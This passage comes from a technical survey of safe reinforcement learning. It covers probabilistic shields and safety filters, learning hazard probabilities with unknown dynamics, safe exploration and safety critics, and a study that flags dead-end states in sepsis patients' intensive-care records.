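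This comparison favours the shield, which had the transition probabilities from the start, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn about the danger from experience. The results are good evidence that a designer who has a safety model should use it, but they provide little evidence about which method is better without one.

### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

The classical shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can offer both guarantees.

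Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and the agent moves from the starting state to a left room or a right room with equal probability. In each room, one action leads to safety and the other to the hazard. The model has five states: the starting state, the two rooms, safety and the hazard.

| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Hazard probability | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
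| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Hazardous | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Hazardous | 0.5 | Yes |
| Hazardous | Hazardous | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the hazardous action. The shield has to allow it, because blocking it would interfere with the acceptable policy that takes the hazardous action only in the left room. By the same reasoning, the shield has to allow the hazardous action in the right room. But then it also allows the policy that takes the hazardous action in both rooms and always reaches the hazard.

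A risk tolerance applies to everything that might have happened, but a shield receives information only about what did happen. When the agent is in the left room, the shield cannot find out what the agent would have done in the right one. The same argument works for a tolerance of 0.01 if the agent enters each room with probability 0.01 and is otherwise safe.

This is consistent with the second theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, under which the best safe policy remains available, because their agent has to assign allowances to both rooms before it knows which one it will enter. The allowances cannot average more than 0.5, so the agent can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This assignment gives the shield the missing information. However, the method suits agents that learn with the shield in place. A policy developed without the shield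 has no allowances, and to add them, a designer would have to work out the policy's hazard probability in every situation.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues also designed shields that work with any policy and keep as much of the two guarantees as possible.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the rises in V_min along the observed history, each weighted by the probability of getting that far. It allows the agent's choices as long as this sum plus the initial V_min is at most p, and after that it allows only the safest actions. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations that did not arise. It starts from the highest hazard probability that any policy could have and subtracts the risk that the agent has demonstrably avoided. While the result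 is above p, the shield allows only choices that bring the result down to p, or the safest actions.

In the three-step task with a tolerance of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to take the risk. The optimistic shield calculates 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 and allows the coin toss. The pessimistic shield calculates 0.271 − 0.0405 = 0.2305 and makes the agent take the harmless action instead. If the agent had chosen the harmless action with certainty, the pessimistic figure would have been 0.19, and the shield would have allowed anything at the second step.

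The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not keep every policy within the tolerance. In the two rooms, it allows the hazardous action on both sides. Its only safety guarantee is that the choices it has allowed so far could have come from a safe policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the tolerance, but it may block an agent whenever the agent's choices so far could have come from an unsafe policy. In the two rooms, it allows only the safe actions.

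A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. There is usually more than one saturated shield. In the two rooms, one allows the hazardous action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing the hazardous action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one, so their program approaches it gradually. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of choices that an agent tried to make. It adds each choice to the allowed set and computes the highest hazard probability that any allowed policy could now have. If this exceeds the tolerance, the program removes the choice.

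The order of the log matters because useless early choices can use up the tolerance. The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must wait until the end of each episode to update the shield. In the two-room example, a program that updated immediately would allow the hazardous action in whichever room the agent entered first. The first episode could then end in the hazard with probability 1.

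#### How much the shields allow

The table shows results for agents that considered only reward, with a tolerance of 0.2. The additive shield is a relative shield that limits the difference from the lowest risk instead of the ratio to it. The figures in brackets are hazard probabilities with the shield in place.

| Environment | Hazard probability without a shield | Choices allowed by the classical shield | By the additive shield | By the shield built from a log |
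|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 91% (0.097) |
| Drone, small map | 0.240 | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 66% (0.200) |
| Drone, large map | 0.912 | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 74% (0.200) |

The additive shield had no effect in two of the four environments and left the agent's risk well above the tolerance in one of them. On the large drone map, it was more permissive than the shield built from a log and kept the risk within the tolerance, but a designer could not have relied on this in advance. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield was no better than the additive one. Only the shield built from a log was both reliably safe and much more permissive than the classical shield.

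Much of this advantage disappears when the tolerance is strict. At a tolerance of 0.01, the log-based shield allowed 22 percent of the same agent's choices on the small drone map, compared with 21 percent for the classical shield. On the large map, both allowed 16 percent. The log-based shield helped more with a cautious agent on the small map, allowing 83 percent of its choices, compared with 55 percent for the classical shield.

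The guarantee can restrict an agent more than necessary. Without a shield, the same cautious agent had a hazard probability of only 0.014, well below the tolerance of 0.2, but the log-based shield with that tolerance still blocked about 14 percent of its choices.

The computing demands were modest. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and even the slowest shield could check about 700 choices per second. In most cases, the log-based shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of construction. The comparison did not include Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield, so there is no direct measurement of which approach gives an agent more freedom.

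### When the most permissive filter is best

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recommends training and using an agent with the most permissive safety filter available, which seems to conflict with the impossibility proof. A safety filter does the same job as a shield, but usually works directly on continuous states such as positions and speeds.

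Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. They prove that an agent with this filter never fails and that learning algorithms still converge. They also prove that a policy within ε of the highest reward in the filtered environment is, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn about safety, and the filter doesn't reduce the reward it can eventually achieve safely.

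The theorem covers random transitions, but it requires a hazard probability of exactly 0. Every possible outcome of an allowed action must stay inside the safe set, and this set must not be empty. Chance may still affect where in the set the agent ends up or how much reward it earns. A robot on a slightly slippery floor with plenty of room meets these requirements. For the braking vehicle, the safe set contains only the stopped vehicle, and for the vehicle in its lane with Gaussian gusts, it is empty.

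The theorem is therefore consistent with Heck and colleagues, who confirm that a shield can be both safe and fully permissive at a tolerance of 0. At higher tolerances, the advice to use the most permissive filter is ambiguous, because several saturated shields may each allow policies that the others block. The choice between them also affects how much reward the agent can earn. If the hazardous action in the right room earns more than the one in the left room, a shield that allows only the left one reduces the agent's reward. Safety and performance are then no longer separate problems, and the designer or the agent has to decide where taking the accepted risk earns the most reward.

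Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. The tasks were to drive to a goal between pillars and to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It had fewer violations than CPO and an ordinary learning agent, but did not eliminate them. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the car came to rest safely. It had no violations in five runs of each task, and its agents earned at least as much reward as the others.

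These results support the theorem in the case where the agent can always stop safely. But one simulated emergency stop proves an action safe only if the real car will behave the same way. If the car's brakes sometimes failed, the filter would have to check every possible slide and might find no action that passed.

### The safety model

All the guarantees above depend on a correct model of the danger. The classical shield requires a model of which outcomes are possible, and the other shields also require their probabilities. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, any behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, so the guarantee no longer applies once such behaviour occurs.

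The model can leave out everything that does not affect safety. In Pac-Man, the remaining dots affect the score but not the ghosts. By ignoring the dots, Jansen and colleagues reduced a model of about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They made the calculation manageable by looking only ten steps ahead and treating each ghost separately, but it still took up to six hours. Another reason they chose a short horizon was that errors in their learned model of the ghosts would accumulate over a longer one.

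Pranger and Könighofer argue that poor software has kept shields out of everyday reinforcement learning, and that building the model is now the main obstacle. To use the TempestPy library, the user writes the model in a specialised language and provides a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The library generates models automatically only for a set of small grid worlds. If the user doesn't know some of the probabilities, they can model those outcomes as an opponent's choices. This gives a worst-case guarantee but usually makes the shield stricter.

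*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from learned models, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds them for agents that learn from recorded data.

Even a small error in the model can break a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a shield with a tolerance of 0.05 lets the vehicle drive to position 2 because, in the model, the brakes hold with probability 0.8 and the hazard probability is 0.2² = 0.04. If the brakes actually hold with probability 0.7, the hazard probability is 0.3² = 0.09, which exceeds the tolerance. If the model also leaves out ice on positions 1 and 2, the shield lets the vehicle drive into a dead end.

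## Learning where the danger begins when the dynamics are unknown

Designers rarely have a correct model of the danger. More often they have records of past behaviour, or an agent that can try actions and count what happens. With enough trials, they can estimate any transition probability as closely as they like, but even a close estimate may not tell them whether the agent is safe in the long run.

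Suppose a machine runs forever and has completed 1,000 steps without failing. If it cannot fail, its hazard probability is 0. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, its hazard probability over an infinite horizon is 1. It would still complete 1,000 steps without failing 99.9 percent of the time, so the test provides almost no evidence about which case is true.

The problem is manageable over a finite horizon. Over 100 steps, the second machine fails with probability 0.0001, so mistaking it for the first does little harm. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, about 30,000 steps without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the hazard probability over 100 steps is at most 0.01.

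### Why finite data may not be enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In their main example, an agent has two actions. One leads to a safe state with probability p, and the other leads to a hazard with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent chooses again. An agent that always takes the first action never reaches the hazard, while one that always takes the second eventually reaches it with probability one. Until one of these transitions occurs, the agent can only guess which action is safe.

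The agent needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) trials to find a good policy with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, this is about 160 trials if p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, it cannot know when it has run enough trials.

The theorem concerns a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). An algorithm with this guarantee finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of trials that depends on the size of the problem and the required accuracy but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues consider objectives written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that a PAC guarantee covering every environment is possible only for objectives whose success or failure can always be determined within a fixed number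 of steps. This is true of "stay safe for 100 steps" but not of "never enter the hazard". The result holds even if the agent has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

They also ran several published learning algorithms on examples of this kind, with up to 150,000 trials. As p fell, the algorithms needed more trials to find a nearly optimal policy 90 percent of the time.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a similar impossibility proof for safety requirements and traces the problem to their sensitivity to small errors. Suppose a machine never fails while it is running, but switching it off always causes an accident. In a learned model, running the machine has a 0.0001 chance of causing an accident at each step, and switching it off has a 0.0001 chance of being safe. Under this model, a machine that keeps running will eventually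 have an accident, so the best policy is to switch it off immediately. In reality, that policy always causes an accident, which the agent could have avoided by leaving the machine running. Every probability in the model is within 0.0001 of the true value, and a smaller error would lead to the same policy.

Discounted reward is much less sensitive to such errors because events in the distant future hardly affect it. This is one reason algorithms for discounted reward can have PAC guarantees. But a designer cannot always translate safety into discounted reward. The same paper shows that in some problems, whatever rewards and discount factor the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest discounted reward is not the safest.

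### What a learner can still achieve

Yang and colleagues list several ways around the theorem. Besides using a finite horizon, a designer can accept a best-effort estimate, which may be no better than "between 0 and 1". The designer can also supply extra knowledge, such as the smallest probability of any possible transition. If this is 0.01 and a particular transition hasn't occurred in 459 trials, the designer can rule it out with 99 percent confidence. But such a figure is hard to justify for rare failures, since the designer would have to know how rare they can be.

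Another option is to learn without a deadline. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* presents an algorithm called Quasar whose estimates converge, with probability one, to the highest achievable probability of reaching a target. If every attempt ends at the target or in a hazard, one minus this probability is V_min. Quasar fixes the value of the target at 1 and of all other end states at 0. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the best estimate in the next state, without discounting. It never estimates transition probabilities, so for 1,000 states and ten actions it stores about 10,000 estimates, whereas a full model could need ten million.

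The proof requires that every episode eventually end, whatever the agent does. Ordinary Q-learning relies on discounting to make errors shrink from one update to the next. Quasar relies instead on the expected time until the episode ends, which doesn't have to be known to run the algorithm. If there are regions where the agent could stay forever, the designer first has to merge each into a single state. That requires knowing which transitions are possible, and finite data may not be enough to determine this.

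On a standard set of test models, a version of Quasar that updates its estimates backwards from the end of each episode found the optimal value every time, with far fewer samples than the best earlier method. However, the guarantee does not give a time by which the estimates will be accurate. The basic algorithm stops learning when no estimate changes much during an episode. If the first episode ends in a hazard, every estimate stays at 0, so the algorithm stops immediately.

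### Exploring only where return is likely

All these results treat trials as harmless, but a real agent that drives over an edge may not get another trial. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, for example, because it cannot recover from a crash.

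They therefore require that if someone recalls the agent at a random time, it must be able to return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. This probability accounts for both chance outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct, which it represents by assigning a probability to each possible model. Deciding whether any exploration policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all cases.

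Averaging the possible models can make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose a rover could drive into a crater whose only way out is a slope that it can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. Its chance of getting out is 0.5 however often it tries, because all the attempts succeed or fail together. In the average model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually.

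Moldovan and Abbeel use the average model but subtract a correction for uncertainty at every step. Ordinary planning methods can compute the result, which is never higher than the true probability of return but can be much lower. If a return path is open with probability 0.8, the corrected figure is only 0.6, so a rover with a required safety level of 0.7 would not take a trip that meets the requirement.

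They tested the method in a simulation of a Mars rover exploring an area of two square kilometres. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the method reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
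| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model without the correction did just as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. In this case, caution helped the rover explore, although a lower safety level helped more than a higher one.

In this test, however, the outcomes of actions are not random. Each slope is either passable or not, and the rover only has to find out which. The algorithm also treats the rover's current position as its new home each time it plans, so the guarantee applies to each plan separately. If ten plans in a row each leave a 0.98 chance of getting back to where that plan began, the chance of getting all the way back to the original start may be only 0.82.

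### Learning a safety critic

Many methods do not build a model at all. They train a safety critic, usually a neural network, to estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to a hazard. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a closely related estimate for states. For a given policy, the estimate φ(s) should satisfy

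φ(s) = 1 in an unsafe state, and φ(s) = E[φ(s′)] in every other state,

where E is the average over the next states s′ that the policy may lead to. The program does not need to know the transition probabilities. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the program moves φ(s) slightly towards φ(s′), and over many such moves the different outcomes average out.

This recursion can estimate a hazard probability from less data than counting accidents requires. Suppose a vehicle that starts three steps from the edge and always brakes has a true hazard probability of 0.008. To estimate this by counting accidents, with a typical error of 10 percent, a designer needs about 12,400 runs, of which about 100 will end over the edge. The designer could instead place the vehicle at each of the three positions 1,200 times, brake once each time, and multiply the three failure rates. This gives the same accuracy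 with 3,600 trials, but about 240 of them end over the edge. Because the recursion needs fewer trials but causes more accidents, a critic of this kind is best trained in a simulator or on past records.

Ganai and colleagues use their estimate in a method called RESPO. In a deterministic environment, RESPO seeks the highest reward without any violations in states from which the agent can avoid them all. Elsewhere, it minimises the discounted total cost of violations and tries to get back to safety. In most states of a random environment, a violation is neither certain nor fully avoidable, so RESPO weights the two aims by probability. If the safest policy has a hazard probability of φ*, reward gets a weight of 1 − φ* and cost a weight of φ*. For the vehicle, the weight on reward is 0.992 three steps from the edge and still 0.8 at the last position.

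These weights balance reward against cost but don't set a risk tolerance. RESPO also defines the safest policy as the one with the lowest discounted cost. Discounting makes distant violations count for less, so that policy may not have the lowest hazard probability, and φ* can be higher than V_min.

Ganai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes would not improve. They report high rewards and few or no violations on a range of simulated robot tasks.

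#### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) want the agent to reach a goal safely with at least a required probability, at the lowest possible cost. They define a certificate as any number that is no higher than a policy's true probability of success. A designer can rely on even an inaccurate certificate because it never overstates that probability.

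In simplified form, their certificate comes from a value that is −1 at the goal and 1 in the hazard. Elsewhere, the value is the discounted average of the next values, kept within certain limits. If a state's value is negative, its size is a valid certificate. Suppose the braking vehicle is one step from the edge and its goal is to stop safely, which it does with probability 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 0.99 × (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 1) = −0.594. The certificate is therefore 0.594, which is lower than the true probability of success.

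The certificate is too low partly because a possible accident lowers it twice, by reducing the chance of success and by adding a positive value. Discounting lowers it further, so an agent that is certain to reach its goal but needs 100 steps has a certificate of only 0.37.

To correct for discounting, Pan and colleagues divide the figure by the average discount over successful attempts, which another network learns to estimate. They note that the corrected figure is no longer a certified limit. If the network underestimates the average discount, the policy looks safer than it is. The learning algorithm uses the corrected figure, so the guarantee does not apply to the policies it produces.

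The table shows how often the trained agents reached their goals. The simpler method gives the agent a signal only when it reaches the goal, while the full method also gives it graded signals on the way.

| Task | Random outcomes | Simpler method | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | No | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | No | 47% | 88% |
| Safety Hopper | Yes | 32% | 94% |
| Safety HalfCheetah | Yes | 44% | 80% |

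The full method also had lower costs than RESPO and several other methods, with similar or higher success rates. This comparison favours the new method, though. Several of the others were designed to limit expected cost, so the researchers rewrote the task in that form and based the limit on what their own method had achieved.

The main tests all required a success probability of only 0.5. When the researchers varied this figure in the Safety Hopper task, values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave a high success rate at moderate cost. Values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply but hardly improved success. The setting therefore affects how cautious the agent is but does not determine its actual risk.

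The main limitation Pan and colleagues name is that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy may meet the required probability even when the certificate does not prove it. For example, if the requirement were 0.7, the vehicle one step from the edge would meet it with a true probability of 0.8, but its certificate of 0.594 would be too low to prove it.

#### Chance in the tests

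Three of Pan and colleagues' five tasks have deterministic outcomes. In the other two, which simulate walking or running robots, they added 10 percent random noise to the actions. When outcomes are deterministic, V_min is always 0 or 1, so a safety critic only has to learn which side of a boundary each state is on. A low number of violations in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the critic can distinguish a hazard probability of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

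Noise of a fixed size is also a mild form of chance. It pushes the robot slightly off course at every step but does not include rare, sudden failures such as a brake that stops working. Only one of the five environments used to test the shield described next comes from earlier work. Its developers built the other four, and in each of these the agent may slip or be dragged into danger.

### A shield that learns the probabilities

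*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines a shield with a learned model. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. During learning, the program counts the outcomes of the agent's actions. After every 1,000 episodes, it uses these counts to calculate a range for each transition probability and then computes a new shield.

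A robust shield uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges. Suppose the vehicle's brakes have failed 200 times in 1,000 attempts. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 90 percent confidence range of about 0.16 to 0.24 for the probability of failure. Two steps from the edge, the hazard probability could be as high as 0.24², or nearly 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robust shield makes the vehicle brake at position 3, although the true risk at position 2 is only 0.04. After 10,000 attempts with the same failure rate, the upper end of the range is about 0.21, so the shield lets the vehicle drive on to position 2.

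An optimistic shield assumes the best probabilities instead, so it would have let the vehicle drive on from the start. This makes data easier to collect but gives less protection while data are scarce.

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. It blocks an action that the agent has never tried just as it blocks one that has often ended badly. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield for 5 percent of its choices and pick any action at random. When they required these random choices to obey the shield too, the agent stopped trying new actions once it had one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed better routes. But a shield that the agent sometimes ignores cannot guarantee safety during training.

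By default, the shield allows an action if its hazard probability over the next 100 steps is at most 5 percent, assuming safe behaviour afterwards. If no action passes, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The researchers ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. The table shows the results of the final policies with the default settings.

| Environment | Main danger | Episodes with a violation |
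|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another aircraft that changes height at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Slipping into holes | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A rewarding road with a risk at each step | 0% |
| Gravity | Drifting into a gravity well | 3.9% |

The aircraft result exceeds the 5 percent threshold. In that environment, the shield usually found no action that passed, so it used the safest ones available. The other aircraft's random movements also took more data to learn than fixed obstacles did. The researchers suggest that the robust shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because the agent had tried it often, which narrowed its ranges, while a safer but less familiar route looked worse.

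Without a shield, the agent in the gravity environment crashed in 99 percent of episodes and earned an average reward of 30. A shield given the true probabilities reduced crashes to 4.5 percent, with a reward of 20. The learned shield achieved a similar crash rate but a reward of only 8. Without the true probabilities, the agent therefore earned less than half as much reward at about the same risk.

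The number of steps that the shield looked ahead also made a large difference.

| Steps ahead | Violations at the crossroads | Violations near the gravity well | Reward near the gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 47% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40% | 13% | 19.4 |
| 75 | 40% | 7% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. A shield that checked 75 steps ahead still let it take the dangerous one. As with the braking vehicle, a check over too few steps detects the danger too late. But checking further ahead with uncertain probabilities makes more actions appear dangerous, which explains at least part of the lost reward.

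Knowing which transitions are possible removes the difficulty in Yang and colleagues' example, because the designer can see which action may lead to the hazard, but it does not do so in general. Suppose each of two actions leads to either a hazard or a safe exit only once in a million attempts. The hazard is nine times as likely as the exit with one action, and the exit is nine times as likely as the hazard with the other. Until the agent has seen several of these rare events, it cannot tell which action is safer.

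### Dead ends in intensive care

In medicine, an agent cannot explore, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They aimed to identify treatments to avoid, which takes less data than finding the best treatment. They defined a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

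They divide the lowest achievable risk of death after a treatment into three parts:

risk = P_D + F_D + M_D.

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies immediately. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both at this step but still dies later despite the best possible treatment. If these are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the total risk is 0.6. This total is the average V_min after the treatment, and a state is a dead end exactly when the total equals 1 for every treatment.

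A neural network learns this total from the records, using an undiscounted reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. A second network learns the highest achievable probability of recovery in a similar way, as a check on the first.

Fatemi and colleagues then require a policy to choose each treatment with probability at most one minus its risk, so it may choose a treatment with a risk of 0.6 at most 40 percent of the time. They prove that this rule limits how often the policy chooses a treatment based on how likely the treatment is to lead to a dead end or immediate death. If that probability is 0.8, for instance, the policy chooses the treatment at most 20 percent of the time.

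The rule gives weak protection. Two steps from the edge, it would let the braking vehicle continue 80 percent of the time, because the lowest achievable risk after continuing is 0.2. A vehicle that continues that often and always brakes afterwards reaches the hazard with probability 0.168, compared with 0.04 if it brakes immediately. At the last position, the rule forbids continuing and allows braking at most 80 percent of the time, so no policy can satisfy it. The risk estimates are therefore more useful for comparing treatments than the rule is for choosing them.

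#### What the flags detected

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. For every four-hour interval, the program had 44 measurements and a record of which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood pressure drugs the patient had received. Because one set of measurements does not fully describe a patient, another network combined the patient's history into an estimated state. The researchers trained the networks on three quarters of the patients and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

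They raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was at least 0.25 and the estimated chance of recovery was at most 0.75. They raised a yellow flag at a lower threshold. To assess a patient's state, they used the median estimate over all 25 treatments instead of the estimate for the best treatment, which was more likely to be an error.

Twenty-four hours before death, the program flagged more than 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. It also identified 2.7 percent of these patients as having reached a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. About a third of those who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors.

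These false positive rates are low, but most patients survive. If the program checked one treatment for each patient in the test group, with the same rates, it would flag about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived, so about one flag in three would be false. It would also miss nearly nine in ten of those who died.

The researchers looked more closely at 151 patients whose records covered at least 24 hours before their first flag and 16 hours after it. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag. Until then, the patients who later died had estimates and standard organ-failure scores similar to those of the survivors. The treatments they received also had worse estimates than the best five of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available and that some patients may have entered dead ends because of their treatment.

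#### Why a flag may not mean a dead end

The evidence that the flags predict death is stronger than the evidence that they detect dead ends. In theory, the estimated risk in a dead end is exactly 1, but the red flag threshold was 0.25. Of the 151 patients in the closer analysis, 77 survived after their first red or yellow flag, so a first flag did not mean that death was unavoidable.

Hidden information can also make an avoidable death look unavoidable. Suppose two infections are equally common and look identical in the records, but each responds to a different drug. Either drug saves half of the patients, so the program estimates a minimum risk of 0.5. A test that identified the infection could reduce the risk to 0. As with the agent that cannot see which door hides the hazard, the cause of the danger is missing information, not chance or the patient's condition.

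A harmless treatment can look dangerous for a similar reason. Suppose doctors can see at the bedside which patients are sickest, but the recorded measurements do not show it. They give these patients a strong drug and the others a weak one. If 90 percent of the sickest patients and 10 percent of the others die whichever drug they receive, the records will make the strong drug look nine times as deadly. Survivors and non-survivors had similar records before the first flag, but this does not rule out the problem, because they may have differed in ways the hospital did not record.

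If doctors in the records never gave a certain combination of drugs to patients in a certain condition, the network has to extrapolate its effect from other cases. In the data, a patient whom that combination would have saved looks the same as one whom nothing could have saved. Some patients also died after a decision to stop treatment, and the program counted those deaths like any others.

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They warn that the networks probably extrapolate beyond the data, and that a red flag does not prove a dead end and should not be used alone to withhold treatment. They had not tested the method on data from another hospital or asked doctors to review its advice. Such a test would show whether the flags predict death there too, but if that hospital's doctors also gave the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, the same harmless treatments would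 look dangerous. To find out whether avoiding a flagged treatment saves lives, researchers would need a controlled trial or much better records of why doctors chose each treatment.
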